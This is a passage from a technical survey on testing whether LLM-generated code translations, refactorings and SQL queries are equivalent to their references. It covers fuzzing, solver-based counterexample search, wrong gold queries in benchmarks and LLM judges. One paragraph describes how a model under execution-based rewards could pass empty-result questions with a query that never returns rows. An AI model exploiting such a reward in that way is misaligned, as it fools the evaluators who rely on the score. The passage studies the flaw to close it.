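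Inadequate unit tests caused 42 of the earlier checks' 88 wrong verdicts. In one pair, both functions calculate how many edits turn one string into another, but the Go version counts characters and the Rust version counts bytes. The project's tests used only unaccented English text, in which every character takes one byte, so the pair passed. MatchFixAgent wrote a test with other characters that exposed the difference. Faults in converting values between languages caused another 27. For example, Oxidizer sometimes turned a Go character into a different Rust character, so the two functions received different inputs.

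MatchFixAgent was wrong in the other 57 cases, and in 30 of them the model had hallucinated. Only 10 were failures to find an input that exposed the difference. In seven, it had found a real difference, but on an input that could never occur. One such input was a table whose only key was 1. The program always numbers its keys from 1 upwards without gaps, and the functions disagree only if a test builds the table by hand in a way the public interface does not allow. Ibrahimzada and colleagues reviewed only disagreements, so they would not have noticed a pair that both checks wrongly accepted.

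### Refactorings that the existing tests accepted

Refactored programs often come with tests, which developers tend to rely on. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how much those tests miss. They asked six models to simplify or speed up Python programs from three benchmarks, or to return the original if they could not change it safely. They then ran each original and its refactored version on 1,000 generated inputs for whole programs or 2,000 for functions, and counted any mismatch as a change of behaviour.

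| Benchmark | Existing tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Changed behaviour | Changed, but passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (21.7%) |

The existing tests therefore accepted about one in five of the programs whose behaviour had changed. A developer whose tests pass needs to know what share of the accepted programs have changed. If the 2,605 refactorings in which fuzzing found no change in behaviour also passed their tests, that share is 202 out of 2,807, or about 7%.

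APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share of faults. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many APPS tests repeat one another. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because APPS programs are longer and more complicated, which makes their faults harder to detect.

The share of refactorings that changed behaviour ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4o to 35.1% for Codestral. All six models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. It is less clear how the share missed by the tests would change, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. The count of 933 also depends on the rules for generating inputs, which GPT-4 proposed and people checked. If a rule allowed an input that the original problem forbids, a harmless difference would count as a change.

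Existing tests can also stop working when the code is correct. They depend on the code's names and structure, and *SemaDiff* (2026) points out that a refactoring can break them without changing behaviour. For example, if someone renames a function, a test that calls the old name fails.

Models can also make mistakes when they write new tests for refactored code. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) had models write tests for programs before and after changes that preserved behaviour. All the tests for the original programs passed, but only 78.9% of those for the changed programs did. Since the programs still behaved as before, the failures were false alarms. GPT-5 Mini did better than average, at 90.9%. An equivalence check can avoid wrongly predicted outputs by using the model only to propose inputs and running the reference to get the expected outputs.

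### Altering the source program

An LLM may have seen a well-known program and its translation in training. It may also translate one version of a program correctly and fail on another that differs only in a variable name. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems by altering the source program before translation. Its tool examines translations of scientific programs from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, into OpenMP, which can run parallel code on ordinary processors.

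Kaizen has 15 ways to edit a program without changing its behaviour. It can add a loop that never runs, declare an unused variable, rename variables, or insert a comment that contradicts the code. It compiles each altered program and runs it on the developers' inputs to confirm that it still works. After translation, it generates new inputs by varying array sizes, numbers of steps and data, and compares the results, usually within the original program's specified tolerance.

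One of the programs simulates neurons that can't fire again for a short time after they fire. Kaizen added two unused variables just before the line that counts down this waiting time. The model removed the variables, as a human programmer might, but it also removed the countdown. The faulty translation gave the right results on all three of the developers' inputs, the largest of which simulated 500,000 neurons for 50 steps. An input with only 1,280 neurons and a single step exposed the fault, because its starting values happened to put a neuron in the affected state.

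In another program, the model replaced 128 parallel threads with a loop of 128 steps, although the table had 768 columns. The loop never filled in the last 640 columns. A test with 128 columns or fewer would not have revealed the error.

Ludwig and colleagues tested three small models, fine-tuned for this task, on 1,583 altered versions of 16 programs. Whether a translation compiled was a poor guide to whether it was correct. One model correctly translated all 61 versions of a program that computes cross products. Its translations of a magnetism simulation compiled 96% of the time, but none matched the original on every input. Some of the zero scores are harder to interpret. In the neuron program and a few others, the generated inputs also exposed bugs in the original CUDA code, so a mismatch there may not mean the translation is wrong.

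Translating many altered versions of a program shows how consistently a model succeeds, which a single translation can't. For a program that estimates values at points on a map, one model translated all 92 versions correctly and another translated only 43. The second model may have failed because of edits that should not matter, although chance in its sampling could also explain some of the difference. Weiss and colleagues tried 51 kinds of harmless edit on C code and found that most had little effect on GPT-4o mini. The main exception was splitting code into more functions.

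Weiss and colleagues also raised the success rate by up to 9% by taking the best result for each file over 20 edited versions. Some of that gain may be real, because different wording can help the model. But each extra version is also another chance for a wrong translation to pass the fuzzer's checks.

### What each kind of input missed

Hassnain ran the broadest comparison so far, testing translations released by the makers of 11 C-to-Rust systems against the original C on new inputs. He found 160 defects in 126 translations, spread across all 11 systems, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 translations. For 81 of those 86, the released check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that exposed the fault.

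| Inputs that the system used | Fault | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tests written by the translator's developers | A function that should append the first n bytes of a text appends all of it | "hello" with n = 1 |
| A million random texts of 10 to 10 million characters | A compressor writes nothing when it should write a short closing block | An empty file |
| A fuzzer, after the problem's example tests | The program crashes | n = 1 |
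| A benchmark's hidden tests | The program rejects a number with a space before it | " 12" |

Several of these inputs are very simple. A person could easily have thought of the empty file, but a million random texts of at least ten characters could never include it. The developers' 14 tests never called the append function. The original project had a test for it, which the Rust version fails.

About half of the 57 defects in the last system came from reading numbers, because Rust's usual function rejects text that C's accepts, such as a number with a space before it. In *Algorithm-Based Pipeline for Reliable and Intent-Preserving Code Translation with LLMs*, Dipto, Mondal and Roy (2026) found that parsing and type conversion accounted for 55% of the runtime errors in translations between Python and Java. In their example, the Java program reads numbers across several lines, while the Python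 version reads only the first line and then runs out of data. A harness that passes numbers directly to a function would not test the code that reads them from the input.

An exhaustive search can miss a bug if its range is too small. One C function computes n(2n − 1), but the model's Rust version computes n². The two agree at 0 and 1 and differ from 2 onwards. The translator's check used a tool that tries every value in a range, but the developers had set that range to 0 and 1. A mistake in the harness also prevented the tool from ever reaching the comparison, so it reported a pass.

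Some checks ran the right input but looked at too little of the result, so additional inputs would not have fixed them. One project's test printed that it had failed but ended with the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code. Another system's compressor put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, and an ordinary decompressor rejects such files. The check ran each file through a repair tool before comparing the contents, and so found that they matched.

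Fuzzing did well when the harness compared full outputs and the fuzzer could reach the right values. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six of the faulty files that Hassnain found among its released translations. However, a fuzzer needs valid inputs, and someone has to define what is valid. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used a model for this in *DIFUZZI*. For a binary search, the model writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into a sorted list and a number to look for, which may or may not be in the list. DIFUZZI tries the generator on 100 random byte strings and prompts the model to repair it if the reference rejects any resulting input. The fuzzer then explores up to 1,000 distinct inputs.

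DIFUZZI detected every faulty mutant of the reference programs. It also detected 92% of the independently written programs known to differ from the references. It missed the other 8% even though its inputs covered, on average, at least 96% of the reference programs' branches. The benchmark's own tests had exposed the differences it missed, so combining developer tests with fuzzing would have caught more than fuzzing alone.

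Hassnain also used mutation testing on his own harnesses. On PtrTrans, one of the 11 systems, his harness caught 91% of the planted faults. On a set of Linux command-line tools, it ran 8,574 cases and caught only 20%. It missed 935 faults there that he could not show to be harmless, and 619 of those were in code that his inputs never reached. The 160 defects are therefore a minimum. He surveyed 34 systems and found only one whose developers had tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

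### Inputs and programs that the check discards

A filter that discards every error also discards evidence about how the programs handle errors. It is still reasonable for a harness to reject some inputs, such as a number passed to a function that expects a list, because the resulting error message is rarely of interest.

*HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of Python functions that do the same job. A model writes inputs for each function, and the harness runs each function on its own inputs. The harness discards any input that causes an error and asks the model for more if too few remain. It then runs both functions on both sets of remaining inputs and treats the functions as equivalent if at least 80% of the outputs match in each set.

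Suppose an old function averages a list and raises an error if the list is empty, while its replacement returns zero. If the model writes the empty list as an input for the old function, the filter removes it. If the model writes it for the new function, the filter keeps it, because the new function returns a value. But each set has 16 inputs in the main experiment, so if the other 15 match, the match rate is still well above 80% and the check would accept the replacement. A caller that relied on the error would then get a zero. If both functions raise errors but of different kinds, the filter always removes the input, so HyClone can't detect the difference.

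Of the pairs that HyClone classed as equivalent, 49% to 51% were labelled equivalent in the dataset. The filter is probably only part of the reason for this low precision, since the models were hardly more precise (53% to 54%) when they judged pairs without running any code.

DIFUZZI's generator has to produce inputs that the reference accepts, and only 8 of 459,000 inputs made a reference fail. DIFUZZI reports a difference if the candidate crashes on an accepted input, but it almost never tries inputs that the candidate answers and the reference should refuse, so a candidate that had lost all its checks for invalid data could score perfectly.

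*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts it as a change of behaviour if a call starts or stops throwing an exception. An unexpected exception may be the difference that matters most to a caller. The paper provides a test for each of 41 faulty refactorings, and several of those tests require that no exception occur.

Filters can remove whole programs too. Dristi and Dwyer began their refactoring study with 4,368 refactorings and dropped 830 that timed out or did not compile. A refactoring that runs forever where the original finished has clearly changed the program's behaviour. Of the remaining refactorings, 26% changed behaviour, and the rate would rise to about 40% if all 830 dropped ones counted as changed. Kaizen similarly excludes a translation from its correctness figures if it runs much longer than the original,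 for example more than ten times as long.

Hassnain also filtered his results, but he published how many cases each rule removed. He excluded 20 of 180 possible defects, most of them because the C program's behaviour was undefined or the input broke a documented condition. He then checked a sample of 12 cases by hand without seeing how an AI assistant had classified them. One excluded case in that sample was a real defect, so he put it back.

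## Comparing generated SQL queries on test databases

Benchmarks for generated SQL usually score a system by its execution accuracy, the share of its queries whose results match the gold queries' results. *OptiSQL* (2026) gives the formula for N questions as

execution accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[result(sᵢ, Dᵢ) = result(sᵢ*, Dᵢ)]

Here sᵢ is the generated query for question i, sᵢ* is the gold query and Dᵢ is the database. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise.

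The formula doesn't define when two tables of results are equal. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, compares them as sets of rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues describe two results as matching if each contains every row in the other. Sets have no order or duplicates, so this comparison ignores row order and repeated rows. If the task is to list products from cheapest to most expensive, a query that lists them in the opposite order passes, as does one that returns every product twice.

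Duplicates can also change a number inside the result, and whether they do depends on the test data. Suppose a clinic's table has one row per examination, with the patient's id in each row. COUNT(id) counts examinations and COUNT(DISTINCT id) counts patients, so the two results differ only if some patient in the test data has more than one examination.

| Ids in the table | COUNT(id) | COUNT(DISTINCT id) | Comparator |
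|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | match |
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | 4 | 3 | mismatch |

On the three-row table, the check would accept either query in place of the other. Adding one more examination of patient 2 would make their results differ. But no extra data would help the check distinguish SELECT id from SELECT DISTINCT id, which list the ids instead of counting them. Their results are equal as sets on every database, so only a comparator that also counts duplicate rows could distinguish them.

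In one example from BIRD, the question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. The gold query uses COUNT(id), a generated query uses COUNT(DISTINCT id), and both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider the question ambiguous, because a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. The generated query fits the wording better, since the question asks for patients. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a faulty generated query that left out a DISTINCT the question required, but passed because the database held no duplicates.

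A tester can expose faulty queries by adding rows that the test database lacks. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a test with nine queries that mishandle repeated rows and four that handle them correctly. The added rows created repeats but left the right answer unchanged. Eight of the nine faulty queries then gave a different result than before, while the results of all four correct queries stayed the same.

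### Test suites of several databases

An early remedy was to grade each query on several databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generated many random databases for each gold query and kept a small set that exercised as much of the query as possible. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, describe the method as a form of mutation testing, in which the mutants are altered copies of the gold query. If the gold query contains COUNT(DISTINCT id) and a mutant has COUNT(id) instead, the suite must include a table with a repeated id to distinguish them.

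A generated query counts as correct only if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the suite. If the gold queries are right, the score is an upper limit on true accuracy, because a wrong query may still return matching results on all of them.

The researchers re-graded 21 models on Spider, an earlier benchmark. Spider's official metric at the time compared the parts of the generated and reference queries rather than their results. It had a false negative rate of 2.5% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected model. The researchers also checked 100 of their verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

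Multi-database suites did not become universal. BIRD and Spider 2.0, two later benchmarks, both grade on fixed databases that come with the questions.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Instead of hoping that a stored database contains the right rows, a tool can calculate which rows would separate two queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues' system, SpotIt, does this with an extended version of VeriEQL, a bounded equivalence verifier for SQL. They explain the method with a table R that has a column of whole-number ids, and two queries:

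Query 1: SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1

Query 2: SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2

The verifier starts with a bound of one row. It gives R a single *symbolic row*, whose id is an unknown integer x, and then describes each query's result in terms of x:

- Query 1 returns one row containing x if x > 1, and nothing otherwise.
- Query 2 returns one row containing x if x > 2, and nothing otherwise.

It adds the condition that the two results differ, then passes all the conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver finds x = 2. On a table whose only id is 2, Query 1 returns 2 and Query 2 returns nothing, so this table is a counterexample. No other integer would work, because both queries return nothing when x is 1 or less and both return x when it is 3 or more. A tester who drew ids at random from 1 to 1,000 would pick 2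 about once in a thousand tries.

If the conditions have no solution, the queries return the same result on every table with at most one row. SpotIt then tries two rows, and so on up to five. COUNT(id) and COUNT(DISTINCT id) always return the same result on a single row, so SpotIt needs two rows to find a difference. An and Rigger give an example that needs three rows, in which one query keeps groups with more than three rows and the other keeps groups with at least three.

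Small row bounds are usually enough. When An and Rigger ran VeriEQL on query pairs from Spider, it found 45% fewer counterexamples with a bound of one row than with a bound of two. Raising the bound from two to three made it 13.6 times slower on BIRD and produced few additional counterexamples. Klopfenstein and colleagues also saw little gain beyond three rows.

The solver works on a mathematical model of SQL, which can differ from the database system that will run the queries. SpotIt therefore replays each counterexample in the SQLite database system and discards it if the results are equal. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples survived. The model also has to cover every operation in the queries. The researchers represented each date as a year, month and day, with rules for month lengths and leap years. SpotIt still can't handle window functions, which can be used to rank rows, for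 example. It supported about 94% to 97% of the BIRD pairs it was given, but only 61% and 51% of the pairs from the two systems tested on Spider 2.0. If SpotIt doesn't support a pair or runs out of time, the generated query still counts as passing.

A verdict of "equivalent up to the bound" can also be wrong. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL accepted two queries as equivalent when a single row is enough to distinguish them. One selected rows where name = 'a', and the other selected rows where name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'. An and Rigger recommend that such tools report "unknown" when their model doesn't cover a feature properly.

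An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, leaves the interpretation of SQL to the database system. It fills small tables with values from a short list, runs both queries and compares the results. For whole numbers, the list starts as 0, 1 and NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. If a query contains the condition age >= 20, SQLWitness adds 19, 20 and 21. It separated 50.6% of the BIRD pairs with these added values and 16.0% without them. The tables start with at most one row and grow. The tool stops after 19 consecutive rounds in which no condition it tracks has a new outcome (true, false or unknown). Checking a pair takes 0.12 seconds on average.

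Between them, SQLWitness and two rival tools separated 1,111 query pairs from Spider and BIRD. SQLWitness separated 923 of these on all ten of its runs and 50 on none. It can't distinguish sorting by longitude from sorting by the absolute value of longitude, because that takes a negative longitude and its list of values contains no negative numbers. A solver can derive a negative value, so An and Rigger suggest running SQLWitness first, since it is fast, and then using a solver on the remaining pairs.

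### Ten systems graded again

Klopfenstein and colleagues used SpotIt to re-grade ten systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. They examined only generated queries that had already passed on BIRD's own database, so scores could not rise. They also tried each counterexample found for one system on the other systems' queries.

Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 points in the results table, although the introduction gives the range as 11.3 to 14.2. Only the top six of the ten systems changed rank.

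| System | Accuracy on BIRD's database | Rank | Accuracy after the search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.2% | 5 | 58.0% | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% | 6 | 55.8% | 5 |

Wrong generated queries explain only part of the drop. For CSC-SQL (32B), 207 generated queries returned the same result as the gold query on BIRD's database but a different result on some other database. The researchers inspected 50 of these and found that the generated query was wrong in 26%, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in most of the rest. If that sample is typical, wrong generated queries account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that this system lost.

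Agreement among the systems was a good sign that the gold query was wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test with queries that SpotIt then showed were not equivalent to the gold query. The gold query was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the generated queries were wrong in two.

One of these questions asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody, where '-' and '+-' both count as normal. The gold query's condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL evaluates this as "rnp is not '-', or '+-' is true", and the text '+-' on its own counts as false, so the query excludes patients marked '-' but keeps those marked '+-'. On BIRD's database, the gold query and a correct query return the same date of birth. But SpotIt's counterexample has one patient, marked '+-', whom the gold query wrongly returns.

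### How many gold queries are wrong

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports the largest error rates for these benchmarks. An AI agent ran test queries against each database and listed suspected errors. Human experts then checked every report and looked for the same mistakes in other questions. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 items (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found an error rate of 32.3%.

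More than half of the faulty items in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data or how the tables are organised. Others involved a lack of outside knowledge. In one Formula 1 database, the status "+1 Lap" means a driver finished a lap behind the winner, but the gold queries did not count these drivers as finishers. A Spider 2.0-Snow query passed latitude before longitude to a function that expects longitude first.

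These rates include errors in the question and its background notes, as well as in the gold query. A corrected edition of BIRD Mini-Dev changed the gold query in 26.5% of items (Zhu and Choi, 2026, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*). Estimates also depend on how thoroughly the auditors check. Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, cite an earlier study that estimated that 6.9% of the gold queries in BIRD's development set were wrong.

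To see how much the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that contained errors, and ran 16 systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Each question is worth a full percentage point, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance, but CHESS's 19-point gain is too large to explain that way.

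Many of the changes involved DISTINCT. For 12 questions, correcting only the gold query changed the grade of CHESS's answer from wrong to right, and in five of those the annotator had left DISTINCT out of a COUNT. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two passes on such questions because it had made the same mistake as the annotator.

Jin and Zhu also changed the data for six questions on which a wrong query would otherwise have matched the corrected gold query. One asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and a query that sorts them as text can pick the wrong driver because it puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000", as 1 comes before 2. The original data didn't expose this fault, so Jin and Zhu inserted a lap of just over 11 minutes.

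### Result matching as a training signal

When a model learns from execution results, a false pass teaches it to repeat the mistake. In the usual set-up, the model writes several queries for each question. Each query gets a reward of 1 if its result matches the gold query's and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes queries with higher rewards more likely.

Zhu and Choi measured how often this reward was undeserved while training the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL found a counterexample for an average of 32.8% of the queries rewarded for matching results. The rate varied between 28.8% and 38.4% and did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the gold query averaged a customer's order totals, while the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

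The true rate of undeserved rewards could be higher or lower than 32.8%. The verifier considered at most two rows per table and stopped after 30 seconds, so it must have missed some differences. It also treated every column as either a whole number or text. But some of the differences it reported may not be real. An and Rigger ran verifiers' counterexamples on the real database system and found that they failed for between 0.6% and 24.4% of all pairs, depending on the verifier and the benchmark. Most of these failures involved ties.

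Because of such limits, Zhu and Choi reduced the reward for a refuted query to 0.8 instead of removing it. Queries that the verifier couldn't handle kept the full reward. The correction is mild because training compares each reward with the average for the same question. If four queries earn 0, 0, 0.8 and 1, the average is 0.45, so the refuted query still counts as a good one. It falls below average only when most of the other queries earn 1.

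The researchers tested the verifier together with a second change, which penalised the model if it skipped a required check of the background notes. Together, the changes raised accuracy by 2.8 points on one corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev and 3.8 points on another. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifier.

Correcting the gold queries mattered more. Experts reviewed a random sample of BIRD's training questions and found errors in 61.1% of them, including 52.1% with a wrong gold query. A model reviewer was right about 90.6% of the errors it reported but found only 24.5% of those present. Training on about 2,500 corrected questions raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points. Training on the original BIRD data, which has 3.8 times as many questions, lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even with the verifier and the penalties. A verifier can only confirm that a query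 matches the gold query, so if the gold query is wrong, the verifier reinforces the error. In one test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

Zhu and Choi also revised the filter conditions in questions whose correct result was empty, so that the correct result always had at least one row. Otherwise, a model could have been marked correct on all of these questions by answering `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which never returns any rows.

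### Correct queries that the comparison rejects

False alarms often come from differences in presentation. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of columns in a different order and columns with different names, such as TotalOrders in one query and OrderCount in the other. It argues that for a business user, rejecting a useful query can be worse than accepting one with a minor flaw.

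A looser comparator can remove many of these false alarms. *ABISS* (2026) describes one that ignores row order, column names and column order. It also accepts extra columns that don't change the answer to the question, such as a count the model used to sort the rows. It still reports a mismatch when the generated query and the reference differ on whether to include missing values.

No single way of comparing results suits every question. Ignoring row order is right for "Which customers live in Leeds?" but wrong for "List the top five products in descending order." Zhu and Choi labelled each training question with the comparison it needs. If a question asks for a particular order, the generated query's result must match the gold query's result in every position. If it asks for "any two papers" by an author, the gold query returns all of the author's papers, and the generated query must return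 two of them.

Equivalent queries can return different results when rows are tied. An and Rigger give two queries that join the same tables in opposite orders and return the department with the fewest employees. Their test data have two departments with one employee each. In MySQL, the queries returned different departments, but they returned the same one after the researchers inserted the rows in a different order. In SQLite, the queries returned the same department with both insertion orders. Zhu and Choi address ties by rewriting the gold query to return every tied row. This makes its result predictable, but a generated query that returns only one of the tied rows then fails the check.

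No comparator can resolve an ambiguous question. Zhu and Choi examined 64 remaining failures of their best model and attributed 44 (69%) to questions with more than one reasonable reading. For example, Fresno is the name of both a city and a county in California. The gold query for "Fresno schools" filters by county and the model's query filters by city, so their results differ.

Matching results exactly works even less well if the query itself calls an AI model, for example to judge the content of a text. *The Stochastic Shift* tested such queries on two database systems. Only 36% of the correct queries passed the execution accuracy check on one system, and 25% on the other.

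### Model judges

A model judge is an LLM that reads the question and the generated query, usually along with the gold query, and decides whether the generated query is right. It can accept a harmless extra column or a second reading of the question without a written rule for each case. It can also be used in some settings where execution accuracy can't be measured. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that live users' questions come without gold queries, and that evaluators may have no database to run both queries on.

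ROSE, the judge built by Pei and colleagues, works in two stages. If the generated query and the gold query return different results, a model first judges whether the generated query answers the question, without seeing the gold query. If the model accepts it, a second model call compares the two queries and looks for a reason to reject the generated one. This call can also label the gold query wrong or the question ambiguous. If the results match, only the second stage runs, to look for queries that matched by coincidence.

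Pei and colleagues tested the method on 585 generated queries about which two human experts had agreed.

| Method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 55.9% |
| LLM-SQL-Solver, an earlier judge, with OpenAI's o3 | 42.1% |
| FLEX, an earlier judge, with o3 | 79.0% |
| ROSE with o3 | 91.8% |
| ROSE with DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% |

The published scores imply that execution accuracy rejected about 60% of the queries the experts considered correct and accepted almost none they considered wrong, so nearly all of its disagreements with them were false alarms. But experts who read a query may overlook a difference that appears only with unusual data, which is the kind SpotIt finds. The researchers also left out every query on which their experts disagreed, probably the hardest ones to judge.

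The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 on its own scored 55.7% on execution accuracy, and Alpha-SQL scored 69.4%. Under ROSE, GPT-5 scored 88.9% and Alpha-SQL 81.1%. Systems fine-tuned for SQL tended to have a smaller gap between the two scores. Pei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models learn the benchmark's conventions, such as which columns to return, and that this raises execution accuracy without making the answers more useful.

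An LLM judge's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. LLM-SQL-Solver did worse than comparing the queries' results. One of its prompts, Miniature & Mull, instructs the model to imagine a small database on which the two queries differ. *The Stochastic Shift* found that the model rejected about 32% of correct queries with this prompt. Showing the model the real results lowered its accuracy further, because they conflicted with the instruction to invent a counterexample. A judge that only imagines a database may get the queries' results wrong, whereas a solver or fuzzer can run the queries on the database it finds.

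Zeng and colleagues add that a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair on different runs, so they run theirs several times. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may judge better. ROSE's reports of faulty gold queries were right 84% of the time with o3 and 62% with DeepSeek-R1. That is accurate enough to give a human reviewer a list to check, but not to correct a benchmark automatically.

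### Queries translated between database systems

Organisations that change database systems have to translate their queries, because each system has its own version of SQL. For example, `||` means "or" in MySQL but joins two pieces of text in SQLite and PostgreSQL. The order of operations can also differ. `3 * 2 || '1'` gives 63 in SQLite, which joins first, and 61 in PostgreSQL, which multiplies first.

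Integer division causes trouble here too. An and Rigger compared two ways of averaging the ages 20 and 21.

| Database system | AVG(age) | SUM(age) / COUNT(age) |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite and PostgreSQL | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

The two expressions are therefore interchangeable in MySQL and SQL Server but not in SQLite or PostgreSQL. VeriEQL, which has one fixed model of SQL, classes them as equivalent everywhere. The table also shows that copying SUM(age) / COUNT(age) unchanged from SQLite to MySQL changes the answer from 20 to 20.5. The correct translation uses MySQL's DIV operator, which discards the fraction.

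An and Rigger used SQLWitness to check 867 reference translations from PARROT, a benchmark for translation tools. For each translation, they loaded the same generated rows into SQLite and the target system, ran the original query in SQLite and the translation in the target system, and compared the results.

| Target system | Translations | Failed to run | Ran but gave a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
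| MySQL | 379 | 32 (8.4%) | 44 (11.6%) |
| PostgreSQL | 488 | 139 (28.5%) | 29 (5.9%) |
| Both | 867 | 171 (19.7%) | 73 (8.4%) |

PostgreSQL rejected far more of the translations, partly because it doesn't allow arithmetic on text unless the query converts it first. MySQL is more permissive, so more of the faulty translations ran and returned a different answer. A developer would notice a query that fails to run, but could easily miss one that returns 20.5 instead of 20.

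Some of the 73 differences may not be translation errors, because An and Rigger count any difference in results, including those caused by ties. Nearly all the PostgreSQL differences came from unpredictable results or integer division. The failures to run are more clearly errors. The benchmark uses these translations as its reference answers, so a tool could lose marks for a correct translation that differs from a faulty reference.

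### Queries rewritten for speed

*QUITE* (2025) defines query rewriting as turning a query into an equivalent one that performs better. The original query is the reference, so there is no ambiguous question to interpret, but the check must still show that the rewritten query always returns the same result.

*ReSequel* (2026), a system that uses an LLM to rewrite queries, compares the outputs of the original and rewritten queries on samples of the data. Sampling keeps the check fast, but a poorly chosen sample can omit the rows that would show a difference between the queries. Suppose a tester independently samples 1% of a customer table and 1% of an order table. The chance of keeping both a given order and its customer is 1 in 10,000, so a query that joins the tables may return almost nothing. If both queries return nothing, the check will count them as matching even if their outputs differ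 on the full data.

*E3-Rewrite* (2025) trains a model to rewrite SQL queries so that they run, keep their original meaning and are faster. It notes that most SQL generators are judged only by whether results match, which doesn't establish the strict equivalence that rewriting needs.

*Logos* (2026) goes further and requires a proof of equivalence. A model predicts whether the two queries are equivalent. If it predicts yes, an AI agent must prove that they are equivalent on every database that fits the schema. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies each step. The system also uses a model to guide a search for counterexamples.

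Ties again cause much of the difficulty. Suppose an inner query selects the ten highest-paid employees and an outer query adds up their years of service. If two people tie for tenth place, the total depends on which of them the database selects. A proof that ignores the order of intermediate results would miss this difference, and one that assumes a fixed order would rely on an order that SQL doesn't guarantee. Logos therefore uses a formal definition of SQL that tracks row order, and it covers only part of the language. Its developers cite industrial evidence that current equivalence checkers still can't handle realistic pairs of queries.

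## Re-testing accepted functions and patches with stronger tests

Researchers have audited benchmarks for Python code much as Klopfenstein and colleagues re-graded SQL queries. They collect programs that a benchmark accepted, write new tests, run them on the accepted programs and the reference solution, and count how many verdicts change. If the reference fails a new test, the researchers must determine whether the test or the reference is wrong before they grade anything.

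### Short functions

HumanEval contains 164 Python tasks, each with a description, a human-written solution and an average of 9.6 tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised that average to 764 with a system called EvalPlus. They gave ChatGPT each reference solution with some of the existing inputs and asked for more difficult ones, which produced about 30 per task. A program then created many variations based on each input's type, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating part of a string or removing an item from a list. For 83 tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that a valid input must meet, such as n > 0, so that no model lost marks on an input the task didn't allow. They used the reference solution's output as the expected answer.

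One task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the list to a set, and Python sets don't preserve order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the original test inputs, but not when the program compared [6, 8, 1] with itself.

| Model (one attempt per task) | Original tests | With the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
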